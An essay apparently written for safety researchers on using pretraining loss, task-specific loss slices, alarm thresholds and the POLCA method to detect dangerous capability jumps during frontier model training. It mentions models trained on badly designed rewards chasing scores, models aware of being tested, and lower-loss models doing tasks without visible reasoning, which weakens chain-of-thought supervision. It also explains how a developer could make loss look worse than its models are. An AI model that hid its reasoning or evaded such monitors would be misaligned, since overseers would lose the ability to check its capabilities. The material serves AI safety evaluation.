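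If this held for dangerous abilities, a monitor could list loss levels and test the model at each one. The list would be hard to transfer between developers, because a loss threshold applies only to the text and tokenizer used to measure it. Suppose two models assign the same total loss, 225 nats, to a passage. If one tokenizer divides the passage into 250 tokens, the loss is 0.90 nats per token. If the other divides it into 225 tokens, the loss is 1.00. The models predict the passage equally well, yet their per-token losses differ by more than those of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Dividing by characters or bytes instead removes the effect of the tokenizer, but the threshold still depends on the text.

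The levels in OpenAI's history are also known only in hindsight. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) quotes the AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky as saying that nobody predicted which capabilities would appear at which point on the scale. Pachocki doesn't specify which capabilities he expects to appear between 0.70 and 0.68. A monitor would need to know whether to prepare for better proofs or better cyberattacks.

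*Language Models Scale Reliably With Over-training and on Downstream Tasks* (Gadre et al., 2024) found clearer trends in average performance across dozens of benchmarks than in performance on individual tasks, which could be difficult to predict. Capability thresholds in safety frameworks concern particular abilities, so it is harder to predict when a model will cross them. A lower loss also doesn't guarantee that a model has become more accurate. Xia and colleagues found that early in training, all their models assigned increasing probability to grammatical sentences that contained hallucinations, and only the larger models eventually learned to make such sentences less likely.

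Within one family of models, the loss at which a skill appeared in an earlier run can still help with planning. In the invented run, the reducible loss is 0.50 nats at checkpoint 50 and falls with an exponent of 0.3. Suppose a skill appeared in a previous, similar run when the reducible loss was 0.45 nats. The new run will reach that level at checkpoint 71. But if the threshold is uncertain by only 0.01 nats either way, the skill could appear anywhere from checkpoint 66 to 77, because the curve is so flat late in training that a small error in the loss level becomes a large error in the date. The forecast is good enough to decide when to begin extra tests, and the developer should start them well before checkpoint 66.

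### The bend in OpenAI's curve

Cotra and Denain plotted the loss (log-perplexity) of OpenAI's models against their release dates and fitted two straight lines. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, which is 7.1 times as fast. This ratio depends on how the trend is fitted, and METR gives a range of four to ten, according to Techkoll's Swedish report *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026).

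Forecasts depend heavily on which of the two rates is used. 机器之心 puts the loss of OpenAI's unreleased November model at 0.732. At the recent rate, OpenAI's loss would enter the range from 0.70 to 0.68 within about two and a half months and fall below it after about four months. At the old rate, it would take about a year and a half to enter that range.

One explanation is that OpenAI was catching up. gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, argues that the company had failed to scale up pretraining for two years and then fixed the problem, which let it apply two years of accumulated research at once, with more computing capacity than before. OpenAI president Greg Brockman had similarly described a model from about March 2026 as two years of research coming to fruition together. gw does not claim to know that this happened, but regards it as the default explanation that others have to beat. It fits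 the long flat stretch in the data. According to Don't Worry About the Vase, pretraining differed little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which were almost three years apart. If the explanation is right, the steep decline should end once OpenAI has caught up.

According to Techkoll, METR finds that Anthropic's loss also seems to have fallen faster in 2026, though less clearly than OpenAI's. The change may be less clear partly because Anthropic's loss had kept declining before 2026, while OpenAI's was relatively flat. A catch-up at OpenAI can explain the unusually sharp bend in its curve, but not the apparent acceleration at Anthropic.

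The bend could also come from the measurement. Don't Worry About the Vase reports that Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, worries that the bend is an artefact, and that OpenAI admits the amount of held-out data is small. The blog expresses doubt that this explains the shape, but raises the possibility that OpenAI did not correct for the new tokenizer introduced with GPT-4o. If the new tokenizer produced longer tokens, the loss per token would have gone up, which would hide some of the real progress around 2024 and could make the flat part of the curve too flat. The new tokenizer would not produce a steep decline two years later unless it had changed again.

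Ord's more specific objection is that OpenAI measures loss on code, and recent models train with more emphasis on code, so their loss could fall without a matching improvement elsewhere. Ivanov's data are evidence against a large effect of this kind. Losses on web text, code and miscellaneous material correlated strongly, and the estimate of progress at fixed perplexity did not depend on which one Ivanov used. However, Ivanov's data came from other companies' open-weight models, so the question is still open for OpenAI's own data.

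The capability indices show no break at the corresponding time. In a research note of 5 December 2026, METR's Megan Kinniment, Manish Shetty and Brian Goodrich offer a possible reason (summarised by Techkoll). Models differ in how effectively they can use additional output tokens, for instance in a longer chain of thought. Using them better can raise benchmark scores while the base model's loss hardly changes. If OpenAI's earlier gains came more from better use of tokens and its recent gains more from better base models, a capability index could rise steadily through both periods. METR presents this as a hypothesis, and its research notes get less review than its research reports.

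The opposite mismatch occurred in 2024. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a series of short posts, nostalgebraist points out that the capability trend of OpenAI's models became about twice as steep when reasoning models arrived. OpenAI's pretraining loss was nearly flat during that period. Anthropic's capability trend steepened by a similar factor only in late 2025, and nostalgebraist suspects that this was the same effect of reinforcement learning. Loss and capability indices have thus each accelerated without the other, so a monitor who tracked only one would have missed a change in the other.

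### Loss as a speed limit

Kaplan objects to using loss as a limit partly because of the jumps from reinforcement learning, and partly because a developer could easily make its loss look worse than its models really are. As 机器之心 recounts the argument, a company could change how it lowers the learning rate at the end of pretraining, add other training objectives, or let the format of the test text diverge from that of the training data. It could also switch to text diffusion, which doesn't rely on the usual next-token loss. None of these changes would necessarily harm the model after reinforcement learning. Customers don't pay for pretraining loss, so a worse figure costs the company almost nothing. To lower its score on a capability index, a company would have to release a worse product or lie about the results, and auditors could more easily discover a lie. Ivanov gives an extreme example: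 a model that never outputs the letter Z has infinite perplexity but could be arbitrarily capable.

A monitor inside the company who uses loss only for diagnosis has less reason to distort it, but the same technical choices can change the loss by accident. An outside evaluator comparing two loss curves needs to know that the test text, its format, the tokenizer and the training objective stayed the same, and when in the learning-rate schedule the developer took each measurement.

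Kaplan's remaining objection is that a cap on pretraining would push companies towards smaller base models with much more reinforcement learning, which could be more dangerous. Anthropic runs thousands of reinforcement-learning environments, and a badly designed reward can train a model to chase scores or misbehave in other ways. Anthropic compared four models that had entered post-training together. On an automated audit of misaligned behaviour, where lower is better, scores improved with the size and strength of the base model, from 3.19 for Haiku 5.5 to 3.10 for Sonnet 5.5, 2.79 for Opus 5.5 and 2.67 for Fable 5.2. Kaplan calls the evidence preliminary. Fable 5.2 was also the most aware of being tested, which may partly explain its good behaviour.

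OpenAI found that models with a lower loss can do more tasks without writing out a chain of thought. This makes supervision harder, because developers read the chain of thought to catch bad intentions. Kaplan acknowledges the problem, but expects the models that supervise other models to improve along with pretraining, and considers unrestrained reinforcement learning the greater risk. OpenAI's finding gives a safety monitor reason to take a falling loss seriously even when no single ability stands out, because a new base model may be able to do more without writing out its reasoning than the model for which the developer designed its supervision.

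Anthropic's counter-proposal keeps loss as an early warning and adds other measurements. These include a capability index for finished models, internal tests of whether a model can evade monitoring, and estimates of how much AI is speeding up AI research and how far humans remain involved. Outside evaluators would work inside the companies with access similar to that of employees, and both Anthropic and OpenAI have committed to this. Kaplan also supports having companies wait some days before using a new internal model for AI capabilities research, so that evaluators have time to test it. The companies disagree about where to set a limit, but both proposals treat loss as one measurement among others.

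### OpenAI's yardstick is already a slice

Although the debate is about "the" pretraining loss, KIberblick's *OpenAI will KI-Tempo an der Perplexity messen* (2026) confirms that OpenAI measured its published figures on its own source code. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026) reports that Anthropic likewise used its own code, so only the slopes of the two curves can be compared. Both companies had in effect chosen a slice of the loss, which is sensible if the concern is AI that can do AI research. Private code is also less likely than public text to have ended up in the training data.

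A developer that monitors only a slice of this kind could miss a change elsewhere. For example, it should not expect the loss on a codebase to give early warning about biology. Ivanov found that losses on individual datasets did not always correlate as strongly as losses on the broader mixtures. Models trained only on Common Crawl, a large public collection of web pages, have been unexpectedly weak at predicting many other kinds of text.

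Even OpenAI's slice is broader than a monitor needs. A company's code contains brackets, variable names, routine functions and perhaps a few passages that only a capable researcher could continue, so the average loss over the codebase can still hide an abrupt improvement on those passages.

### What a smooth curve within one run supports

The 13 models in OpenAI's series span about four years. Each contributes one point, which doesn't show how the model changed during training. The line through these points could be smooth even if there were many jumps within the runs, and it could bend without a jump in any of them. The evidence for the perplexity proposal therefore can't show what a smooth curve within a run means.

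A smooth loss curve within a run is good evidence against a sudden improvement across a large part of the text, unless other tokens became worse by a similar amount at the same time. In the invented run, the average loss normally falls by 0.003 nats a day at the midpoint. If the loss on one percent of the validation tokens fell by 3 nats overnight, the average would fall by an additional 0.03 nats, ten times the usual daily amount, which would be easy to see. A smooth curve is also good evidence that the run is healthy, and it lets the developer forecast the final loss and roughly how strong the base model will be.

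A monitor who has only the overall loss curve could justifiably say that the run is following its forecast and that no large share of the test text suddenly became easier to predict. That would not rule out a new dangerous ability, because a narrow skill may be too small to show in the average, a long task can become feasible without any jump in the loss, and reinforcement learning can still add a great deal of capability, as it did with o3.

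The overall loss can depart from its forecast without a jump in capability. It may drop because the developer lowered the learning rate or changed the mixture of training data, and it may rise because of a hardware fault. A departure is still a reason to find out which tokens' losses changed, but the average doesn't show this. A developer who gives an outside evaluator only a smooth loss curve therefore hasn't shown that it looked for dangerous abilities. The evaluator should ask for the losses on individual tokens, or for the saved checkpoints needed to compute them.

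## Building loss slices for capabilities named in advance

A monitor who wants something narrower than a whole codebase has to decide which tokens to measure. For capabilities named in a safety framework, that choice starts from the wording of the threshold. According to the Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Biosafety Thresholds* (2025), the biological thresholds of its member companies share a core criterion, which is whether a model can significantly help people with limited scientific expertise to obtain, produce or deploy biological threats, compared with other available resources.

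The Forum also lists narrower abilities that would be strong signs of such help, and a monitor can build loss slices for some of these. One is expert scientific reasoning, such as predicting the results of unpublished experiments. Its slice could be the words that state the results in papers published after the developer collected the training data. Another is troubleshooting laboratory protocols. Its slice could be the words that name the cause of failure in written accounts of failed experiments. Help with acquiring materials is harder to capture, because success depends more on suppliers than on text.

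The monitor can build and debug these slices using text about ordinary laboratory work. For the hazardous version, a few specialists can keep the text and share only the losses, since the people who read the curves don't need to see the text.

### Choosing the tokens

The simplest slice is held-out text from the domain. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, built one to test whether removing medical text from the training data makes a model worse at medicine. They used medicine as a stand-in for dangerous subjects because their models, of 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters, were too small to show dangerous abilities. Their medical slice came from PubMed, a database of biomedical articles. A language model removed the articles that were not about medicine, and a further pass removed unrelated tokens from the rest. This pass matters because most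 of a medical article is ordinary prose. If only one token in fifty depends on the skill, a 3-nat drop on those tokens lowers the loss of the whole slice by only 0.06 nats.

A closed test, which has fixed answers, gives a smaller and purer slice. The monitor shows the model a question and measures the loss on the tokens of the correct answer. The usual test of dangerous knowledge is the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP). Its biology section has 1,273 multiple-choice questions on subjects that are closely related to biological weapons but harmless in themselves.

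Test questions can measure the wrong thing, however. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) found that always choosing the longest option gives 46 percent correct answers on the biology part of WMDP, where blind guessing gives 25 percent. Three language models all answered 405 of the questions correctly from the answer options alone. O'Brien and colleagues removed these and kept the other 868 as a "robust" set. *Token Buncher* (2025), a paper on preventing harmful fine-tuning, says that a significant portion of WMDP is benign specialist knowledge. Its example is a question about methods for screening DNA orders, which is a safety measure. A drop in loss on such questions would mostly reflect progress in ordinary biology.

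To separate a skill from general knowledge, the monitor can measure the same answer tokens *y* twice, once with only the question *q* and once with a passage *c* that contains what the model needs:

$$G = \ell(y \mid q) - \ell(y \mid q, c)$$

The gap *G* is the number of nats that the passage saves. With invented figures, different kinds of progress look like this:

| State of the model | Loss without passage | Loss with passage | Gap |
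|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 3.0 | 2.5 | 0.5 |
| Better at scientific prose in general | 2.5 | 2.0 | 0.5 |
| Better at using a supplied passage | 3.0 | 1.0 | 2.0 |
| Has learned the facts themselves | 1.0 | 0.8 | 0.2 |

General progress lowers both losses without changing the gap between them. The monitor should still plot both losses, because the gap also widens if the loss without the passage rises. Guessable questions can be found the same way, by removing the question instead of the passage. If the answer is just as likely without the question, the model isn't using it.

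O'Brien and colleagues ran an experiment close to this, though they measured accuracy instead of loss. They had a language model write 1,000 questions from the abstracts of biology papers, then tested their own models with and without the abstract. The models trained without hazardous biology text still did well when they could read the abstract, so they were able to use information in a passage even though they had not learned it in training.

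Every slice also needs a harmless control that resembles it in everything but the feared skill, including question format, answer length and starting loss. Rathi and Radford used two controls for their medical slice. Biology articles from the preprint site bioRxiv were the close control, and articles on science and philosophy were the more distant one. Using both is sensible. If the developer adds more biology papers to the training data, the loss on the close control also falls, which prevents a false alarm. But if a control is too close, it depends on the same skill as the slice, so both losses fall together and the jump is hidden. O'Brien and colleagues left virology out of their benign biology questions because it overlaps with the questions in WMDP.

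### What the aggregate loss predicts

Most slices fall as a model improves, so the monitor needs to know how far a slice should have fallen by now. Brandfonbrener, Anand and colleagues (2024), in *Loss-to-Loss Prediction*, trained 528 models on six datasets and compared their losses on different texts and tests. They found that one can predict the loss on a slice from the loss on the training text with a shifted power law:

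$$\hat{L}_s = K\,(L - E)^{\kappa} + E_s$$

Here *L* is the aggregate loss, *E* and *E*<sub>s</sub> are the floors of the two losses, and *K* and *κ* are constants that researchers fit to the data. Such predictions remained accurate for models trained with 20 times as much compute as the largest model used in the fit.

Brandfonbrener and colleagues measured only finished models. *LLMs on the Line* (Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer et al., 2025) used more than 6,000 checkpoints, many from the middle of training. The formula fit these well too, except for some with a high loss, typically from early in training. It even worked on a set of science questions on which the model never beat chance, so a monitor can have a baseline long before the model gets answers right.

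Mayilvahanan and colleagues also found that changing the training data moved the curve substantially. Changing the tokenizer or the architecture generally made little difference, and changing the model's size or the optimiser settings made almost none. A developer could therefore estimate the baseline before a large run by training small models on the same data, but would have to estimate it again after any change to the data mixture. Most of the models behind this result were far smaller than frontier models, so the developer should check the baseline against the first part of the large run.

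The alarm then rests on two numbers. The departure *d* is the amount by which the slice is below its predicted loss at checkpoint *t*, and the rate *r* is the change in the departure since the previous checkpoint:

$$d_s(t) = \hat{L}_s(t) - L_s(t), \qquad r_s(t) = d_s(t) - d_s(t-1)$$

The departure adds up gains that are too slow to notice from one day to the next, while the rate shows when a fast gain is happening. The monitor subtracts the control slice's departure and rate, which removes effects common to both slices, such as those of a change in the learning rate. The baseline should come only from earlier checkpoints or earlier runs. If the monitor refits it every day with the newest data, the baseline will follow the jump and the departure will shrink.

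A straight line would be a poor baseline. Brandfonbrener and colleagues found that *κ* is often below 1 for test questions, which means that the slice falls faster and faster relative to the aggregate loss. In the invented run, the reducible loss falls from 0.81 nats at checkpoint 10 to 0.50 at checkpoint 50. If *κ* is 0.5, a small drop in the aggregate loss at checkpoint 50 comes with a 27 percent larger drop in the slice than the same drop did at checkpoint 10. A monitor using a straight line would see the slice move further and further from it even if there were no jump.

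Brandfonbrener and colleagues conclude from their smooth curves that the loss on test answers is predictable and shows no sudden emergence. This is a serious objection to looking for departures from the predicted curve, but it applies mainly to whole tests. A test with hundreds of questions averages over items that the model may learn at different times, so it can hide jumps just as the aggregate loss does. A slice should therefore be small enough for a single skill to dominate it. Even in a slice that small, a dangerous skill might arrive exactly on the predicted curve. Whoever runs the monitor should also decide in advance what level of slice loss calls for a capability test, and use the baseline to forecast when the run will reach it.

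### How large a departure should raise an alarm

The skill group in the invented run has 10,000 tokens. If the losses on single tokens are independent and have a standard deviation of 3 nats, the standard error of their average is 3/√10,000, or 0.03 nats. A 3-nat drop is a hundred times as large, so it would be unmistakable. This standard error overstates the noise when comparing checkpoints, because the same tokens are used at each one and much of the spread between them cancels. The standard error of the rate depends on how much each token's loss changes from day to day. If those changes have a standard deviation of 0.5 nats, as assumed earlier, it is 0.005 nats.

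Tokens from the same document are not independent, though. If each document contributes *m* tokens and the correlation between any two of them is *ρ*, the standard error grows by a factor of

$$\sqrt{1 + (m-1)\rho}$$

With 50 tokens per document and a correlation of 0.1, the error rises by a factor of 2.4, from 0.03 to 0.073 nats. The 10,000 tokens give about the same precision as 1,700 independent ones. To improve the slice, the monitor should add documents instead of taking more tokens from each.

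The number of slices also affects how many false alarms the monitor raises. Suppose it reads 200 slices at each of the 100 checkpoints and raises an alarm whenever a departure exceeds three standard errors. If the noise is normally distributed, each reading has a 0.00135 probability of exceeding this threshold by chance. Over 20,000 readings, that produces about 27 false alarms in a run where nothing happens, or roughly one every four days, and people would soon stop investigating them. Raising the threshold to 4.6 standard errors reduces the expected number to about 0.04 per run.

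| Slice | Standard error (nats) | Bar at 3 standard errors | Bar at 4.6 standard errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 independent tokens | 0.03 | 0.09 | 0.14 |
| 10,000 tokens, 50 per document, correlation 0.1 | 0.073 | 0.22 | 0.34 |
| 868 test answers, each counted as one token | 0.10 | 0.31 | 0.47 |
| 100 test answers, each counted as one token | 0.30 | 0.90 | 1.4 |

On a large slice, the higher bar delays detection only slightly. If a 3-nat transition takes 14 checkpoints to go from 10 to 90 percent of its drop, and the error is 0.073 nats, the slice crosses the lower bar eight days before the middle of the transition and the higher bar a day and a half after that. On a slice of 100 answers, however, the higher bar would miss a drop of 0.8 nats, the median drop measured by Wang and colleagues. Even on the largest slice in the table, it would also miss the slow gains in the earlier 50-step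 task, for which success per step is the better signal.

Real noise has more extreme values than a normal distribution, so the monitor should test the alarm threshold on real data, for example by building a few hundred harmless slices with the same procedure and counting how often they cross it. Requiring two alarms in a row prevents fewer false alarms than one would expect, because a slice that is off its baseline by chance today will probably still be off tomorrow.

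### Hazardous knowledge in trained models

O'Brien and colleagues provide the closest public evidence on how scores on a hazardous-knowledge test change with what a model has learned. They trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models on 550 billion tokens each. One model was trained on unfiltered data, and the others on data filtered to remove documents with terms typical of hazardous biology. The table gives the percentage of WMDP biology questions that three of the models answered correctly. In the cloze version, the researchers measure the probability of each of the four answers separately, without showing the model the options together. They take the answer with the highest probability, adjusted for length.

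| Training data | All questions | Guessable questions | Robust questions | Cloze version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 53 | 73 | 43 | 36 |
| Strong filter | 40 | 49 | 35 | 24 |
| Weaker filter | 41 | 57 | 34 | 27 |

Random guessing would score 25 percent. On the full test, the filtered models seem to have kept about half of the unfiltered model's lead over guessing, but on the cloze version they kept almost none of it. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that models learn general tricks for multiple-choice questions, which would explain the difference. Someone tracking the full test during training could therefore mistake better test-taking for greater knowledge of biology. The cloze version is also the closest to a loss slice, since both use the probabilities the model assigns to the answers.

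These are final scores. O'Brien and colleagues also publish curves for fine-tuning the finished models on hazardous text, but they publish no curve across pretraining checkpoints, and no other group appears to have published one for a test of this kind. But O'Brien's group has released intermediate checkpoints for most of its models, so anyone with modest computing resources could measure a slice at each one. The filtered models are close to capability-blocked runs, so researchers could also use them to count false alarms.

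Research on harmless skills has gone further. *What do Language Models Learn and When?* (2026) tracks the order in which skills emerge in nine open models of 410 million to 13 billion parameters, using about 20 checkpoints from each. With so few checkpoints, a fast transition can start and finish between two of them, so a developer who wants to pinpoint when a skill emerges needs to save checkpoints more often.

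Existing tests may also be too easy for a frontier run. The *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026), a safety assessment of an open coding model, reports that four open models scored between 78 and 86 percent on the biology part of WMDP, with uncertainties of about two percentage points. A frontier model would probably reach this level well before the end of pretraining, and after that its accuracy would have little room to reflect further gains.

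### When the right answer becomes likelier but accuracy does not rise

A loss slice built from correct answers doesn't show whether the wrong options are also becoming likelier, a problem Xia and colleagues had already encountered. In *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?*, Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024) traced this problem through the calculation that turns probabilities into a test score. They used five model families, including many intermediate checkpoints, and twelve multiple-choice tests.

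The calculation of multiple-choice accuracy begins with the log-probability of the correct answer among everything the model could write. On ARC Challenge, a set of school science questions, the correlation between this log-probability and training compute was above 0.75 for about 90 percent of the questions. The next step divides the probability of the correct answer by the total probability of the available options, after which only 40 percent of the questions had a correlation that high. Scoring the result as right or wrong lowered the correlations further.

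The link between loss and accuracy weakens when the wrong options enter the calculation. Schaeffer and colleagues give the example of a four-option question on which the model gives the correct option a probability of 0.4. The model answers correctly if the remaining 0.6 is spread evenly, with 0.2 on each wrong option, but incorrectly if it is all on one of them. The loss on the correct answer is 0.9 nats in both cases.

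The same thing can happen over time. Suppose the probability of the correct answer rises from 0.05 to 0.15 while that of the best wrong option rises from 0.06 to 0.20. The slice falls by 1.1 nats, a clear transition, yet the model still prefers the wrong answer. To catch this, the monitor should record the loss on every option and calculate the margin:

$$m = \ln p_{\text{correct}} - \ln p_{\text{best wrong}}$$

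In this example, the margin goes from −0.18 to −0.29, so the model has moved slightly further from answering correctly. Accuracy is the share of questions with a positive margin, so it could soon jump if many questions are clustered just below zero. The monitor has to calculate the margin for each question separately. Schaeffer and colleagues found that questions with the same probability of the correct answer can differ by many orders of magnitude in the probability of the wrong options, and that these differences do not average out.

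For text without fixed options, a monitor can use the rank of the right token in a similar way. *Relative-Based Scaling Law for Neural Language Models* (Yue, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) points out that loss doesn't measure whether any wrong token is ranked above the right one, which matters when a model always writes its most likely token. The paper measures how often the right token is among the model's top predictions. A monitor can record this from the same computation that produces the loss.

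Later studies confirm that accuracy can't simply be inferred from loss. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) re-examined published data and found that task performance closely followed a linear scaling law in only 39 percent of cases. It also found that seemingly harmless changes to the experiment could alter the trend completely.

Data more detailed than average loss can improve forecasts of task accuracy. In *Neural Neural Scaling Laws*, Hu, Pan and colleagues (2026) trained a small network to forecast a model's accuracy on 66 tasks from the first fifth of the model's training run. The network received the model's earlier accuracies and its probabilities on 256,000 individual tokens. Its forecasts were off by 2.0 percentage points on average, compared with 3.6 for a standard curve based on average loss, even though the researchers gave that curve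 the true future loss.

However, much of this gain came from the earlier accuracies. On MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge, the error was 3.6 points for the standard curve, 2.1 for a version of the network given only past accuracies, and 2.0 for the full network. Token probabilities helped more on HellaSwag, a test of everyday common sense, where they cut the error from 0.9 to 0.5 points. A monitor should therefore run the test itself at regular checkpoints and record the loss slice.

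### Leaked tests, filtered data and knowledge without skill

The loss on a slice can also drop because test questions have got into the training data. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of biological risks from AI, warns that this inflates a model's apparent ability. When questions have leaked, the loss falls much more on their published wording than on reworded versions. The model also becomes better at predicting the question and the wrong options, which knowing the answer would hardly help with. Chang and colleagues found that sudden improvements don't normally depend on the order of the training data, so a drop whose timing changes with that order probably comes from particular documents. The developer can search for them in the text that the model processed between the checkpoints before and after the drop.

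Filtering can have the opposite effect, so that the loss on a slice makes the model look safer than it is. In one method that Rathi and Radford tried, the model still reads the medical tokens, but training doesn't adjust the weights to predict them. The loss on medical text then stays high partly because the filter acts directly on that loss. For this reason, they also tested their largest models on exams and open questions. In this case, the results agreed with the loss. Filtered models scored around chance on two medical exams, and with token filtering, answers to open questions were correct about a tenth as often as without filtering.

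Filtering raises a slice's loss far above its baseline, while the loss on a close control barely moves. When Rathi and Radford replaced the medical tokens with a blank marker, their largest model did no better on medical text than an unfiltered model trained with 1/7,000 of the compute. But a high loss shows only that the model lacks the knowledge, which a user may be able to supply. O'Brien and colleagues' filtered models could use hazardous information given in a passage, and none of the defences the team tested withstood fine-tuning combined with such a passage. The loss with the passage is therefore the more important of the two paired measurements for a run on filtered data.

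Finally, a model can know a subject without being able to act on it. *The WMDP Benchmark* (2024) acknowledges that its multiple-choice questions measure only whether a model retains hazardous knowledge and may miss dangers that appear in longer tasks. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) reports that most earlier biology tests relied on a single query, which is a similar weakness. The Frontier Model Forum adds that information alone may not overcome practical obstacles such as access to a laboratory.

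The loss on factual answers can drop while the loss on the words that name the cause of a failed experiment stays on its baseline. A monitor has a stronger reason to run a full capability test if both losses drop than if only the first does.

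## Finding jumps that nobody named in advance

A slice can only detect a skill that someone thought to name. One way to find other skills is to group tokens whose losses fall at the same time and see what they have in common. The monitor in the invented run already records the data for this, the losses on all 10 million validation tokens. Kangaslahti, Rosenfeld and Saphra (2025), in *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training*, tried this method and found that it misses some skills. One token may depend on several skills that the model learns at different times, so its loss curve can blend several drops into one gradual decline. The model can also learn unrelated skills at the same time, in which case their tokens may be grouped together.

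Their method, Projection Oriented Loss Change Allocation (POLCA), therefore splits the loss a second time, dividing each token's change in loss among the directions in which the weights moved.

### How POLCA works

The weights at checkpoint *t* are a list of numbers, *θ*<sub>t</sub>. Training moves this list through a space with one dimension per weight, where a direction is a combination of changes to many weights. The loss curves sharply along some directions and is almost flat along others. The Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss, describes this curvature, and its top eigenvector is the direction of greatest curvature.

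Kangaslahti and colleagues compute the top eigenvector at regular intervals, each time excluding the directions they have already found. This gives a set of mutually perpendicular directions *b*. Very sharp directions often reflect oscillation rather than learning, so the researchers discard any direction along which the average loss rose over the run.

Next they work out how much each direction contributed to the change in loss on each token *x* between two checkpoints. The contribution is roughly the slope of the token's loss along *b* times the distance the weights moved along *b*, plus a correction for curvature:

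$$\text{POLCA}_t(x,b) \approx \langle b, \nabla \ell(x;\theta_t)\rangle\,\langle b, \theta_{t+1}-\theta_t\rangle + \tfrac{1}{2}\,c_b(x)\,\langle b, \theta_{t+1}-\theta_t\rangle^2$$

The angle brackets give the component of a vector along *b*, and *c*<sub>b</sub>(*x*) is the curvature of the token's own loss in that direction. Measuring this curvature for every token would take too much compute, so the researchers instead scale the average curvature by how much the token's slope changed compared with the average slope.

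Suppose the weights move 0.2 units along one direction, where a token's loss falls by 3 nats per unit, and 0.1 units along another, where it rises by 4 nats per unit. Ignoring curvature, the first movement lowers the loss by 0.6 nats and the second raises it by 0.4. The recorded loss falls by only 0.2 nats, which hides both changes.

Adding up the contributions from the start of training gives each token a cumulative curve for each direction, called its projected loss:

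$$L_b(x,t) = \sum_{i=0}^{t-1} \text{POLCA}_i(x,b)$$

The researchers drop the tokens whose projected loss rises along a direction, then group the remaining tokens by their projected loss curves using HDBSCAN, an algorithm that finds dense clusters and leaves outliers unassigned. They do this separately for each direction, so a token that depends on several skills can belong to several clusters.

Finally, they date the breakthrough in a curve *f* by comparing the change over the next *Δ* steps with the change over the previous *Δ* steps:

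$$\text{break}(f) = \arg\max_t \big([f(t+\Delta)-f(t)]-[f(t)-f(t-\Delta)]\big)$$

A cluster has a hidden breakthrough if this date, averaged over its tokens, comes after *τ*, the point when the ordinary loss curve has flattened.

Kangaslahti and colleagues describe the date this definition gives as the start of the breakthrough, which is right for a quantity that rises, such as accuracy. For a falling loss, the expression as printed is largest where the drop levels off, so finding where the drop begins requires reversing the sign. The definition also sets no minimum size, and even a curve that only wobbles has a point of greatest acceleration, so a hidden breakthrough may be very small.

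### Three-digit addition

The first experiment used a task whose skills the researchers already knew. They trained a three-layer model with 9 million parameters for 10,000 steps to add two three-digit numbers. Every 20 steps, they measured the loss on 5,000 output tokens from 1,250 sums. They computed 50 directions in total. The model has to learn addition for each digit position and, for some digits, to carry a 1 from the column to the right.

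Clustering the ordinary loss curves largely recovered the digit positions, but it did not separate out the tokens that involved a carry. In the cluster with the most carries, only 51 percent of the tokens involved one. With random digits, about 45 percent of tens digits and 50 percent of hundreds digits receive a carry, so the cluster was hardly better than a random draw from those columns. Clustering on POLCA's second direction alone produced a cluster in which 90 percent of the tokens involved a carry. The purest cluster in any direction was 97 percent carries, and it contained 74 percent of all the carries that the algorithm assigned to a cluster.

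| What the researchers clustered | Carries in the purest cluster | Clusters with a hidden breakthrough |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary loss | 51% | 0% |
| Step-to-step change in ordinary loss | 52% | 0% |
| Loss change due to single weights | 79% | 2% |
| POLCA with random directions | 90% | 3% |
| POLCA with curvature directions, checkpoints shuffled | 86% | 30% |
| POLCA as designed | 97% | 36% |

The middle column makes POLCA look somewhat better than it is. It reports the best cluster from up to 50 clusterings, while the ordinary loss had only one, and the researchers had tuned the clustering settings on this task. Random directions also did well, which suggests that much of the gain in purity comes from splitting the loss, whichever directions are used. The choice of direction matters much more in the last column, which counts changes after step 1,000, when the average loss had flattened.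 Those late changes are the most important ones for a monitor to detect, so random directions, though easy to compute, would not be enough.

The researchers could also pick out the purest cluster because they knew which tokens involved a carry. A monitor looking for an unnamed skill would have all the clusters but no such labels for choosing among them.

### English text

The second experiment was closer to that situation. Kangaslahti and colleagues trained a three-layer model with 40 million parameters on 115 million tokens of English Wikipedia. They followed 12,600 validation tokens and computed 30 directions, then removed the four along which the average loss rose, leaving 26.

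To label the clusters, the researchers used software that marks the part of speech of each token and the three tokens before it. A label counted as simple if one or two parts of speech covered at least 70 percent of the cluster. Of the 26 directions, 22 had at least one cluster with a simple label. The researchers then read the ten examples nearest the centre of a cluster and refined its label by hand.

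One cluster consisted of the words "to" and "from" after the first clause of a sentence. Along another direction, the projected losses of two clusters mirrored each other, so movement that helped the model predict one cluster made it worse at predicting the other. One contained appositives (noun phrases that rename the noun before them), and the other contained similar-looking phrases that were not appositives, such as items in a list. Clustering the ordinary loss curves instead revealed a simpler skill, completing nouns that span several tokens, and no breakthroughs except very early in training.

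All these skills are grammatical, partly because a part-of-speech label can't describe much else. A cluster of correct deductions in a chemistry problem would probably have no simple label. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about whether POLCA can find the kinds of skills listed in safety frameworks.

A hidden breakthrough is not necessarily a transition. In these examples the tokens' actual loss stayed smooth, so the model's predictions improved gradually and a user would not have noticed a jump. The drop in loss along one direction may mean that a mechanism is forming, so the monitor has a reason to look at those tokens and test the checkpoint.

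### Grouping tokens by how the model predicts them

An older approach groups tokens without following them through training. In *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023) proposed that models learn discrete skills, and looked for these skills in the gradients of a finished model. The gradient of a token's loss shows how each weight should change to improve that prediction. If two tokens have similar gradients, the model probably uses the same mechanism to predict both.

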